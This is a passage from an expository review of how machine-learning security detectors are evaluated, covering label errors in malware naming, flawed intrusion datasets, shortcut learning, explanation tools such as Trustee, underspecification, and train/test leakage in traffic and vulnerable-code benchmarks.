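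Tools that name malware can also agree on a wrong name. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,172 malicious Android apps that experts had described in published reports. It compared the experts' name for each app's family, or group of related malware, with the names from two tools that combine antivirus verdicts. The tools gave the same wrong family for 25% of the apps that both named. Models trained on the experts' names reached about 97% accuracy, and models trained on the better tool's names reached about 60%. When the tool's errors were replaced with the same number of random ones, accuracy was around 90%. A model can average out random errors, but it learns consistent ones. A test that used the same tool's names would then count those learned errors as correct.

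Deciding whether an app is malicious is easier than naming its family. The two tools found a malicious verdict for all but 37 (0.45%) of the 8,172 apps. However, experts had already studied and written about these apps, so the share without a malicious verdict is probably higher for unfamiliar malware. For newer kinds of input, even the basic verdict can depend on the scanner. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares scanners on 67,453 "skills", which are packages of instructions and files for AI agents. VirusTotal gave a suspicious or malicious verdict for 8% of the skills it could judge. Another scanner, SkillSpector, raised a warning for 50%, and the scanners' warnings overlapped very little. SkillSpector's warnings are only advisory, but using them as labels would produce a very different test set from using VirusTotal's verdicts.

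### Artificial network traffic

Researchers who study network attacks often can't rebuild a test from real traffic, because it contains private information and even experts struggle to label it. Most public datasets therefore come from small test networks where scripts simulate both the users and the attackers. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) reviewed 89 public datasets in *Network Intrusion Datasets* and concluded that such networks tend to be too simple. They cite a study which found that many of the recorded denial-of-service attacks would not have worked.

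*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) inspected the traffic in seven popular datasets by hand and found six recurring flaws.

| Flaw | Example | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor diversity | Every denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS 2017 hit the same web page | The attacks look nearly identical, so a few packet sizes give them away |
| Highly dependent features | In UNSW-NB15, the attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from the others, which affects a counter in each packet | This counter and the protocol alone separate the classes with 98% accuracy |
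| Unclear ground truth | Name lookups make up 55% of the working connections in ToN-IoT's denial-of-service class | A detector gets credit for recognising background traffic |
| Wrong labels | The makers of CIC-IDS 2018 labelled whole stages of one attack as harmless | The score can go up or down |
| Traffic collapse | Attackers in several datasets aimed at closed ports, so the attacks failed at once | Failed attempts look alike, and a random split puts near-copies in both training and test data |
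| Artificial diversity | Machines in Bot-IoT resent more than 34% of packets, while 3% is a normal maximum | Random noise makes an easy task look difficult |

Artificial diversity has the opposite effect from most of the other flaws, but it can mislead just as much. People would be suspicious if a simple program scored 100%, but an accuracy of 99.7% makes it look as if a sophisticated detector has nearly solved a hard problem.

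Flood and colleagues found such a case with LUCID, a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks. LUCID uses ten features from each of the first ten packets of a connection and had an F1 of 0.997 on CIC-IDS 2017. A random forest using only three features (two totals of packet size and the duration) matched that score. Most of the remaining errors involved failed connections, and when Flood and colleagues removed those connections, the random forest made no mistakes. LUCID may still be useful on varied traffic, but this dataset cannot show whether its complexity helps.

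They then gave a random forest just one feature at a time. For 38 of the 65 attack types they could measure, the best single feature gave an F1 of at least 0.95. This is not always a flaw, since some attacks send an unusually large number of packets and can be recognized by that alone. But Flood and colleagues saw little connection between most of these features and how the attacks work. One feature identified the Hulk attack almost perfectly in CIC-IDS 2018. CIC-IDS 2017 contains the same attack and the same feature, but there a model that used only this feature labeled no Hulk connections correctly.

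Wrong labels can also hide a detector's ability. CADE, a program that looks for kinds of attack absent from its training data, had an F1 of nearly 1.00 on one attack in CIC-IDS 2018 when it could use the time of each connection. All the attacks had taken place within short periods, so CADE could identify them by their times. Without the times, its F1 fell to 0.05 with the original labels but was 0.996 with corrected ones. On another attack, its F1 was 0.87 with the original labels and the times, and zero with corrected labels and no times.

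Researchers can make artificial traffic more varied. Flood and colleagues generated new denial-of-service attacks with 60 combinations of page size and connection speed. Within the most uniform group of connections, the share of near-identical pairs fell from 98% to 62%. They also looked at 38 papers, mostly from leading conferences, that used the seven datasets, and found that hardly any of the researchers had inspected the raw traffic.

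More recent reviews describe similar problems. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) finds methodological flaws in most of the widely used benchmarks, and *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) reports high scores alongside unrealistic data for industrial control systems. *SoK: How Are Flows Labeled?* (2026) examines 14 datasets of encrypted traffic, which researchers use to train programs that recognise an application or website without reading the content. The makers of nine had filtered the data without saying so. In one dataset, a fixed rule that used only the server's name identified the right class 95% of the time, against 2.4% for guessing. In another, the same kind of rule was right only 4% of the time, so each dataset needs its own check.

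CIC-IDS 2017 was still among the most used benchmarks in November 2026, according to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), although researchers had documented its errors and released a corrected version years before. That study uses the corrected version and also removes duplicates and connections with conflicting labels. These repairs make the labels more reliable, but they cannot make the attacks more varied. All the denial-of-service attacks in the corrected version still hit one web page.

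## Checking what the model has learned to recognise

A shortcut leaves traces in the trained model, as the link to Google Play did, so a reader can look for one even though the list of data sources may be missing or incomplete. There are four ways to do this, from least to most effort: compare the detector with a trivial baseline, explain its decisions, alter its inputs, or make new examples of the attack. The best-known cases date from 2022 or earlier, and their detectors are a poor guide to current products, but researchers were still finding shortcuts with these tests in 2026.

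### Trying a trivial baseline

Kitsune is an attack detector designed to run on cheap devices with little computing power. It learns from normal traffic only. For each packet, it computes 115 statistics and feeds them to a group of autoencoders, neural networks trained to reproduce their input. If they reproduce a packet's statistics badly, Kitsune treats the packet as suspicious. Its developers tested it on a two-hour recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, in a network of three PCs and nine such devices.

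Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window. They found the range that holds the middle half of the counts in clean traffic, and raised an alarm whenever a count lay outside that range by more than 1.5 times its width. They also compared VulDeePecker, a neural network built to find buffer errors, with a linear model that has an eighteenth of the parameters. A buffer error occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than fits. VulDeePecker processes pieces of code in order, word by word and symbol by symbol, while the linear model uses only runs of three symbols and ignores where they occur.

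| Test data | Detector | AUC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai recording | Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 0.1% |
| Mirai recording | Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Code with buffer errors | VulDeePecker | 0.984 | 81.8% | 2.9% |
| Code with buffer errors | Linear model | 0.986 | 96.3% | 2.9% |

On the code, the linear model finds many more of the errors, even though the AUCs are almost equal. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so it can hide a large difference at the threshold that matters.

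Counting packets works because the attack produces so much traffic in this recording. Harmless traffic also seems to stop when the attack begins, after 74 minutes, which made Arp and colleagues suspect that someone had merged separate recordings. They argue that results on this recording don't justify using twelve autoencoders. They don't claim that Kitsune fails on other attacks, or that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where the infection would probably make up a tiny share of the traffic.

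A high baseline score may only mean that the task is easy, as with the single-feature tests on network attacks. The detector may still be using a shortcut when the baseline scores low, because the shortcut may be too complicated for the baseline to learn.

The test still finds problems. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise which application had sent an encrypted packet. The network read the first 600 bytes and was right 93.6% of the time. A simpler model that used only three numbers from the header was right 93.3% of the time. Those numbers were the two ports, which direct data to the right program, and the sequence number, which tracks the position of data in a connection. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of ports and protocol appeared with no other application in the dataset.

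Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, screen the data before anyone trains a detector. For each field in a packet, they calculate the adjusted mutual information with the label:

AMI = (I − E) / (max(H₁, H₂) − E)

Here I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. E is the average value of I when the labels are shuffled at random, and H₁ and H₂ are the uncertainty of the field and of the label separately. AMI is about 0 for an unrelated field and 1 if the field and the label determine each other. Subtracting E matters because a field with thousands of different values will match the labels fairly well by chance.

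Ranking traffic fields by how much information each shares with the label can help find shortcuts. In 19 public traffic datasets, addresses and ports regularly ranked near the top. A person then has to decide which of the top fields are shortcuts, since a genuine sign of an attack would also rank high. The ranking can miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of fields, although Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model uses as a shortcut must share some information with the label and should therefore appear near the top. For example, if traffic is malicious exactly when two bits differ, and each bit is 0 or 1 equally often in both classes, neither bit alone helps predict the label, even though the two together determine it.

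Wang and colleagues also checked whether a field behaves the same way on different networks by comparing a fast, stable network with a slow one that lost packets. The TCP window size, which limits how much data a sender can have in transit at once, had very different distributions on the two networks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical, was 2.36 for window size and 0.06 for packet length. A detector that relies on window size may therefore have learned to recognise the condition of the network.

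### Explaining the decisions

A baseline shows that a shortcut could produce the score, but not that the detector uses it. Explanation methods estimate which parts of the input drive the detector's decisions. Arp and colleagues applied one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, to VulDeePecker. It works backwards from the network's output and divides that output among the symbols of the input. They then counted how often each symbol ranked among the ten most relevant in a piece of code. INT1, a placeholder for a number, was in the top ten for 71% of the pieces, an opening bracket for 61% and a comma for 26%.

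Brackets and commas are common in both safe and unsafe code. The placeholders often stand for buffer sizes, and Arp and colleagues had noticed that some sizes occur almost only in safe code. For example, 115 of 116 buffers of size 32 and 96 of 100 buffers of size 1,024 were in safe code. The researchers concluded that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artefacts.

This is plausible, but the buffer sizes are weak evidence for it. The two sizes account for 216 buffers in a collection of 39,757 pieces of code. Size 100 occurs 6,364 times, and 68% of those are in safe code, close to the 74% of all pieces that are safe. The placeholders also replace the actual numbers, so the network cannot distinguish a buffer of 32 from one of 100. A more serious problem is that VulDeePecker keeps only 50 symbols of each piece. Without the rest of the code and the actual numbers, it can be impossible to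 tell whether the data fits into the buffer.

Relevance scores explain one decision at a time. Trustee, which Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built for network detectors, describes the model as a whole. It trains a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, to imitate the detector:

1. Run the detector on its training data and record its answers. The tree learns from these answers and not from the true labels, because it should copy the detector's mistakes as well.
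2. Draw a random share of the data, for example 30%, and train a tree on part of it.
3. Try the tree on the rest of that share. Wherever the tree and the detector disagree, add the input to the data again with the detector's answer, so that later trees meet it more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity. For a classifier, fidelity is the tree's F1 when the detector's answers count as correct.
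5. Cut this tree down to the few branches that handle the most inputs.
6. Repeat the whole procedure, for example 10 times, and keep the tree that agrees most with the others.

An expert then reads the tree and decides whether its questions make sense. Trustee needs only the detector's outputs, so a buyer with suitable inputs can use it on a finished product.

Cutting the tree down makes it readable. Jacobs and colleagues reduced one 899-node tree, for a detector trained on CIC-IDS 2017, to three branches. For Kitsune, a tree with three branches explained 94% of the variation in the anomaly scores, and both of its splits were based on the recent volume of packets. This is consistent with the success of the packet-count rule.

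In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) used Trustee to test whether Windows malware detectors recognise malicious behaviour or merely packing, which means compressing or encrypting a program file. Software companies pack programs to protect their code, and criminals do it to hide theirs. Mohammed and Zhang trained a neural network on six mixtures of 4,396 malicious and 4,396 harmless programs. All the malicious programs were packed, while the packed share of the harmless ones rose from 0% to 100% across the mixtures.

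They then looked up each important feature in the program files by hand. Some 85% to 90% of these features were traces of packing, technical details of the file or fragments of text, with no clear connection to malicious behaviour. This is to be expected for the first five mixtures, which contained no unpacked malware, so the rule "unpacked means harmless" always held. In the sixth mixture, every program was packed, so packing alone could not distinguish malware from harmless programs, but most of the top features were still artefacts.

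Explanations can also show that a model has learned to recognise which dataset an input came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports this for filters that look for malicious prompts.

### Removing or altering the suspect features

Once an explanation identifies a feature the detector may rely on, the next step is to change that feature and see whether the detector's answers change. Jacobs and colleagues did this with a neural network that detects whether traffic runs through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel. The network reads the first 784 bytes of a session, and its makers had reported precision and detection rates of at least 99.9%. Trustee reduced it to a decision tree with three questions, each about a single byte, and the tree matched all of the network's answers on the test data.

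None of the three bytes has anything to do with VPNs. All the ordinary sessions in the dataset began with an Ethernet header, which carries the addresses of network cards. About 90% of the VPN sessions lacked this header, so their remaining bytes appeared earlier. In most VPN sessions, byte 49 held the number of the transport protocol, which was always 6 or 17. In ordinary sessions, it held part of a network card's address, usually a larger number. Checking whether byte 49 is at most 17 therefore classifies nearly all the sessions correctly. The other two bytes corrected the exceptions, such as two computers whose addresses had a small number in that position.

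Jacobs and colleagues then overwrote parts of the test data. For the three bytes, they replaced the values in VPN sessions with those from randomly chosen ordinary sessions. The table shows averages over both classes.

| Bytes altered | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

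Changing the three bytes did not make the network mislabel the VPN sessions, though it would have if the network had worked like the tree. Other bytes in the headers separate the classes just as well, so the network could still tell them apart. When several features carry the same information, a tree needs only one of them, so the one it uses reveals little about which ones the network uses.

The network did little better than chance only when Jacobs and colleagues altered the first 128 bytes. This strongly suggests that it had learned next to nothing from the remaining 656. However, even a detector with a sound rule might fail this test, because real traffic doesn't contain sessions with 128 scrambled bytes. Jacobs and colleagues warn that altered data must stay realistic.

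They tried to respect this with Kitsune by spreading out the requests that infected devices use to search the local network, rather than scrambling the packets. This kept the attack to a modest number of packets per second, and its anomaly scores fell into the range of harmless traffic. As a side effect, some harmless packets now got unusually high scores, probably because Kitsune's statistics for each packet depend on the packets before it.

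Retraining avoids part of the problem, because the new model is trained without the removed feature. When Cherepanov and colleagues blanked out the ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers in their test packets, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 50.2%. A new network trained on packets without these fields reached 91.1%. As with the programmers' templates, the original model depended on features that the same method could do almost as well without.

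A good score after retraining doesn't prove that the model's rule is sound, because it may have learned another shortcut. That happened with nPrintML, which turns every bit in the headers of a connection's first five packets into a feature, 4,480 in all, and has a program choose and train the model. It had an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS 2017. Trustee's tree started with the time-to-live, a counter in each packet that every router on the way lowers by one. The counters differed because the attacks in that dataset came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. Jacobs and colleagues removed the counter and retrained the model, then did the same with each suspicious field they found next, until only the optional settings of the TCP protocol were left. The model trained on that field alone still had an F1 of 0.990.

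Wang and colleagues blanked out or randomised suspect fields in six datasets and found no simple pattern in the results. Randomising addresses and ports lowered one neural network's accuracy from 0.39 to 0.26 on ransomware traffic, but only from 0.980 to 0.973 on another malware dataset. On that second dataset, blanking out sequence numbers raised accuracy slightly, to 0.986. The researchers advise against deleting the same fields everywhere, because an address may be a useful clue, for example on a factory network that hardly changes.

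Language models can now alter text less crudely. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to propose patterns that a classifier might use as shortcuts, each written as a small program, such as a check for the word "never". They keep a pattern if it goes with the same label in both halves of a sample. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the meaning. A second language model checks that the meaning is the same, and the small program checks that the pattern is gone. If the classifier's confidence in the label that goes with the pattern falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

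Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on a standard task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The BERT model used nine of ten patterns in the training data, and the related RoBERTa model used only six. In a separate test classifying opinions as positive or negative, they found patterns in the data but none that the classifier used. The method can only find patterns that the language model generates and can write as a program. None of these tests involved a security detector.

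A suspicious correlation in a dataset is a reason to test the model, because the model may not have learned to rely on it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes classifiers trained on recordings in which a background sound accompanied the target, such as wind with birds. Four of five classifiers got worse when the background was missing from the test. The fifth, trained to recognise dogs with a clock in the background, hardly changed.

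### Making new examples

New examples avoid unnatural inputs because they come from real software. They also take the most effort to obtain. Jacobs and colleagues used them to check a detector for Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in widely used encryption software. The attacker sends a short message but claims it is much longer, and a vulnerable server fills out its reply with whatever is in its memory.

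A random forest trained on CIC-IDS 2017 recognised Heartbleed perfectly, but the test set contained as few as three Heartbleed samples. A detector that caught only half of all such attacks would find all three one time in eight. Using Trustee, Jacobs and colleagues found that the size of the server's largest reply was enough to pick out the attacks. When they removed this feature, the time between the server's packets worked almost as well. A large reply is a reasonable sign of Heartbleed, but the times were long simply because the attacker in the recording never closed the connection between messages.

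Jacobs and colleagues then ran 1,000 new attacks with the same tool and closed each connection once the server had replied. The detector missed all of them. The change was realistic, because an attacker has no reason to keep the connection open.

They also tried nPrintML on traffic from the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Suricata, a conventional detector with hand-written rules, supplied the labels. The sample had about 1,350 connections each of denial-of-service attempts, port scans (searches for open entrances to a computer) and traffic that raised no alert. The average F1 was 0.282, compared with 0.999 in the original test. nPrintML found none of the denial-of-service attempts and 14% of the port scans.

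Suricata also makes mistakes, but wrong labels cannot explain the whole drop in performance. Jacobs and colleagues had not expected the model to carry over to a real network, and they found the cause of its failure on port scans. Most scans in the training data consisted of a single packet, so the model had learned to identify scans by the absence of a second packet. On campus, most scanners sent a second packet to break off the connection.

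New examples can also help to repair a detector. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that makes it easier to record new traffic. The researchers used it on four models that detect password guessing, which they trained on campus traffic and tested on traffic between commercial cloud services. They used Trustee to look for shortcuts, and changed how they recorded traffic to remove the ones they found.

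| Training data | F1 on campus | F1 in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| First recording | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| More varied machines | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Separate connection for each guess, more varied harmless traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

In the first round, all four models relied on the time-to-live, which was almost the same for all the harmless machines on campus. In the second, they relied on the TCP window size instead. After the third recording, Beltiukov and colleagues saw no obvious shortcut. By then, campus scores had fallen and cloud scores had risen, so anyone who chose a model by its score on the familiar campus data would have picked the one that did worst in the cloud.

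Recording more of the same traffic worked less well, with F1 between 0.67 and 0.82 in the cloud. The final scores may be slightly too high, since the team saw the cloud results after every round. The models' performance also still depended on the attacker's software. When Beltiukov and colleagues switched to another password-guessing program, the average F1 was about 0.85, rising to 0.93 after they added that program's traffic to the training data.

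### Why equal scores can hide different rules

Jacobs and colleagues describe these failures as cases of underspecification. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model it produces then depends on chance details of training.

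D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. At first, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case numbers are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, β could be 0.3 and D 10, or β could be 0.7 and D 2. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second.

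Neural networks have millions of such free choices. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test pictures, the 50 models performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A model's score on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

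They saw something similar in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models again differed only in random elements of training, but their AUCs varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Some extra variation was expected, because there were only 287 pictures from that camera, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not fully explain it (p = 0.007).

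If a shortcut raises the score beyond what a sound rule could reach, training will always favour it, so the data has to change. In an underspecified case, a sound rule would score just as well as the shortcut, but nothing ensures that training finds it. One copy of a detector may then hold up in new conditions while another, trained on the same data, fails. A vendor that retrains its detector, even on the same data, would therefore have to repeat the check on the new copy. It could also report how much the results vary between several copies.

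### What explanations can miss

The Heartbleed case shows a limit of Trustee. Its tree identified Heartbleed by the size of the server's reply. The new attacks produced replies of about the same size, so the tree should have flagged them, but the random forest missed them all. A tree can imitate a detector almost perfectly on familiar data and still mispredict its behaviour on unfamiliar data, where a buyer most needs the prediction.

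Explanations also vary by chance. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on this detector without the final selection among trees, most of the trees largely agreed, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of inputs. Because of this kind of variation, Mohammed and Zhang repeated their analysis on samples with little overlap. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a tree's smallest branches mostly reflect accidents of the training data, but cutting them off may also remove a branch that covers a rare attack.

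LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, explain single decisions, so a user has to combine many explanations to see a general rule. Beltiukov and colleagues applied both to 100 random connections from their first recording, and the time-to-live was the most important feature in all 100. They write that this still does not show whether the models had learned a shortcut, because a feature can be important in each case for a good reason.

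Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) describes the usual checks and applies them to five security datasets. If an explanation method has found the features that matter, the prediction should flip when those features change and stay the same when only the others do. The method should also identify the same features each time it is run. These checks rely on altered inputs, so they have the weakness that the VPN experiment showed. A method can also pass all of them when the model relies on a shortcut, because it is still describing the model correctly.

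Jacobs and colleagues stress that finding one shortcut is enough to show that a detector is unreliable, but failing to find any does little to show that it is reliable. Cherepanov and colleagues observe that an analyst must also know the protocol and the application to understand what a highlighted byte means. Trustee could identify byte 49, for example, but someone had to open the recordings to notice that most of the VPN sessions had no Ethernet header.

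## Checking that the test data was not seen in training

Some test information leaked into the model in almost three quarters of the papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed. This can happen in several ways, and each needs its own check.

| Route | What happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | The training set contains copies of test items | Strip the formatting and search for identical items on both sides of the split |
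| Shared recordings | A random split puts pieces of one recording on both sides | Keep whole recordings, machines or servers on one side |
| Preprocessing | Developers calculate frequencies, averages or feature rankings from all the data | Calculate them from the training set alone |
| Tuning | Developers choose settings by their test scores | Choose settings on a validation set and use the test set once |
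| Pretraining | A language model's training text includes the benchmark | Test on items published after the training text ends |

### Copies, preprocessing and tuning

Exact copies of test data in the training set are the easiest leak to find. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, looked for them in four collections of program functions used to train detectors of vulnerable code. After removing spaces and line breaks, they found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes had an exact copy in the training set, compared with 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. Duplicates had already been removed from DiverseVul, but the method missed copies that differed only in spacing. The stricter search would still miss a copy in which one variable had been renamed.

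A preprocessing leak is harder to notice because no test item enters the training set. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, 2026) describes a detector for Cobalt Strike, a tool that intruders use to control infected computers. The data consists of 17,577 encrypted connections from 62 recordings of real infections. Some features are fingerprints of the encryption settings, each replaced by its frequency in the data. Counting the frequencies in all the data instead of the training part alone raised F1 by 0.28. Some fingerprints occur almost only in malicious traffic, so the overall count gives the model information that it would not have about a new recording. The 0.28 gain must come from a weaker version of the detector than the final ones, which scored 0.76 and 0.83 on these features, because adding 0.28 to either score gives more than 1, the maximum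 F1.

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues also admit that they tuned the depth of their decision trees on the same five parts of the data that they used for the reported scores. Such tuning inflates scores more when developers try more settings or use a smaller test. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good settings on a test with 100 malicious apps, and the true detection rate is 90%. Chance moves each measured rate by about 3 percentage points, so the best of the 20 would score 5.6 points too high on average if the results were independent. In practice the excess is smaller, because the developer tests every setting on the same apps. With 10,000 malicious apps, the excess would be at most about half a point.

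### Connections from the same recording

Classifiers of encrypted traffic often rely on packet sizes and timing. Researchers usually split the connections at random between training and test data, which can put connections from the same recording in both. Those connections share a device, a network and often a server, so a model can score well by recognising the recording.

*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) measured the effect on two public datasets. 5G Traffic has 75 recordings, each of a single app, and the task is to sort 164,348 connections into six categories such as online games and video conferencing. CESNET-QUIC22 covers four weeks of traffic between many users and many servers on a national research network, in 18 categories. The researchers trained their own neural network and AppScanner, a simpler method from 2016, under several splits. The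 table gives macro-F1, the average of the categories' F1 scores.

| Split | 5G, neural network | 5G, AppScanner | CESNET, neural network | CESNET, AppScanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.781 | 0.768 |
| Whole recordings (5G) or days (CESNET) kept apart | 0.567 | 0.640 | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| Servers kept apart | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.588 | 0.566 |

Leakage does not explain the whole drop on the 5G data. Several apps have only one or two recordings, so placing each recording entirely in training or entirely in the test set can remove an app from training altogether. In one split, every connection from the game Roblox was in the test set, and the only training examples of its category came from another app, Zepeto. The network then had to recognise an unfamiliar app, which is harder than recognising a familiar one in a new recording.

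On the CESNET data, separating the training and test data by day or by user made no difference to the score. The score fell only when the test data came from servers that were not in the training data. Splitting by day would not have protected a researcher from an inflated score, so a reader needs to know what a split kept apart and whether that separation mattered for the data in question.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a quick check. They train a small decision tree on one identifier at a time, such as the server's address, and measure how well it predicts the category under each split. On the randomly split 5G data, the server's address alone scored 0.999 and the name of the recording 0.983. The neural network is given neither, but it may be able to infer them from packet sizes and timing. They recommend choosing a split under which no identifier predicts the category much better than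 guessing. Their own 5G split doesn't meet this standard, because the server's address still scored 0.765 when each recording was kept entirely in training or entirely in the test. Separating servers as well as recordings would be safer, though 75 recordings may be too few to do that.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, found similar drops on USTC-TFC, a dataset of traffic from malware and ordinary applications. YaTC, a pretrained traffic model, had a macro-F1 of 99.1% under a random split, but 75.2% when all connections started by one machine had to stay on the same side of the split. On a dataset of VPN traffic, the same change lowered its score from 78.3% to 23.2%. A simple linear model lost 24 points on USTC-TFC and 31 on the VPN data.

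Yu and colleagues then varied the amount of overlap. This gives better evidence of leakage than comparing two splits, because a stricter split can also make the task harder. When they raised the share of sender addresses that appeared in both the training and test data from none to all, accuracy rose by 33 points for the linear model and 32 for ET-BERT, another pretrained model. When they masked addresses, ports and similar identifiers and retrained the models, the gain was only about 8 points. They also split individual packets at random. With one packet per connection, this gave almost the same score as keeping connections whole. The gap widened as they included more packets from each connection, and reached 18 points on the VPN data.

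Even a split by recording can leave in a shortcut that many recordings share. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* reports that, in the data from internet-connected devices, a random split raised detection rates by up to 14 points compared with a split by recording. However, the makers of the dataset had recorded each kind of attack in its own period, so a model could still learn from the split by recording that certain dates meant an attack. Under that split, adding the time of each connection raised the macro-F1 of a model based on decision trees from 92.6% to 99.3%.

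Related items also make a test look larger than it is. In the Cobalt Strike data, the label depends only on the destination address, and connections between the same two machines share several features. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues count 2,132 separate groups among the 17,577 connections. Malicious connections make up 55% of the total, but they fall into only about 90 groups (4.2%). A margin of error that treats all 17,577 connections as independent would be much too narrow.

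Keeping test data out of training does not correct wrong labels either. *SoK: Where Do Flow Labels Come From?* (Huang and Yang, 2026), the audit of 14 traffic datasets, examines datasets whose makers gave every connection in a recording the same label, including background traffic. Connections that look identical can then have different labels. Huang and Yang calculate the highest balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers per class) that a classifier can reach without seeing addresses, names or other identifiers. It is between 0.56 and 0.76 for the public datasets of this kind. A classifier that scores much higher on these datasets has used some other information.

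### Leaks and labels in vulnerable code

Evertz and colleagues deliberately leaked test data into training to measure the effect on detectors of vulnerable code. For each of three collections of functions, Devign, DiverseVul and Ding and colleagues' PrimeVul, they fine-tuned CodeT5+, a language model for code, on 60% of the functions and kept 20% for testing. They then trained five more models with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set added to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost linearly with the amount leaked.

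A simple calculation gives a similar result. If a model answers every leaked item correctly and its accuracy on the rest is unchanged, its share of correct answers rises from s to s + p(1 − s), where p is the share of the test that leaked. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.2, the gain is 0.1. F1 does not follow this formula exactly, but the formula helps to judge how much a known leak matters. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions also appear in the training set. If a model scored 0.68 with these copies, it would have scored roughly 0.63 without them.

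StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.68 on BigVul but only 0.03 when Ding and colleagues tested the same model on PrimeVul. Since only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, flagging every function would have given 0.05. Training on PrimeVul raised StarCoder2's score to 0.18. Copies of test functions in the training data can explain only a small part of the drop. PrimeVul also keeps functions from the same code change together, because developers often fix one mistake in several places at once, and its test code is more recent than its training code. Its labels and share of vulnerable functions also differ from BigVul's, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences.

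The labels may matter a great deal. Most collections label every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable, although many of those functions were changed only to fit the fix. Ding and colleagues checked 50 of Devign's "vulnerable" functions by hand and found that 24% were vulnerable. They cite similar checks that found 25% for BigVul and 60% for DiverseVul. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 100 from each collection and found 47% for Devign, 39% for BigVul and 65% for DiverseVul. The two teams used different rules for borderline cases, but both found many wrong labels. Ding and colleagues estimate that 86% to 92% of PrimeVul's labels are correct, depending on the labelling method.

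PrimeVul also includes pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. These pairs are a useful check because the two versions share most of their text, so a model cannot tell them apart by general style or topic. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 labelled both functions correctly in 2.3% of the pairs and called both harmless in 88%. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of the pairs right, though it would also flag half of all harmless code.

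### Functions that nobody can judge alone

A high score is suspicious when the input does not contain enough information for a correct answer. VulDeePecker, which reads only 50 symbols, was an early example. Evertz and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models, which process text in units called tokens and ignore anything beyond a fixed limit. Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection in their survey used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens or fewer. They report that about 49% of the vulnerable functions in the three collections are longer than 512 tokens (42% in Devign, 52% in DiverseVul and 65% in PrimeVul).

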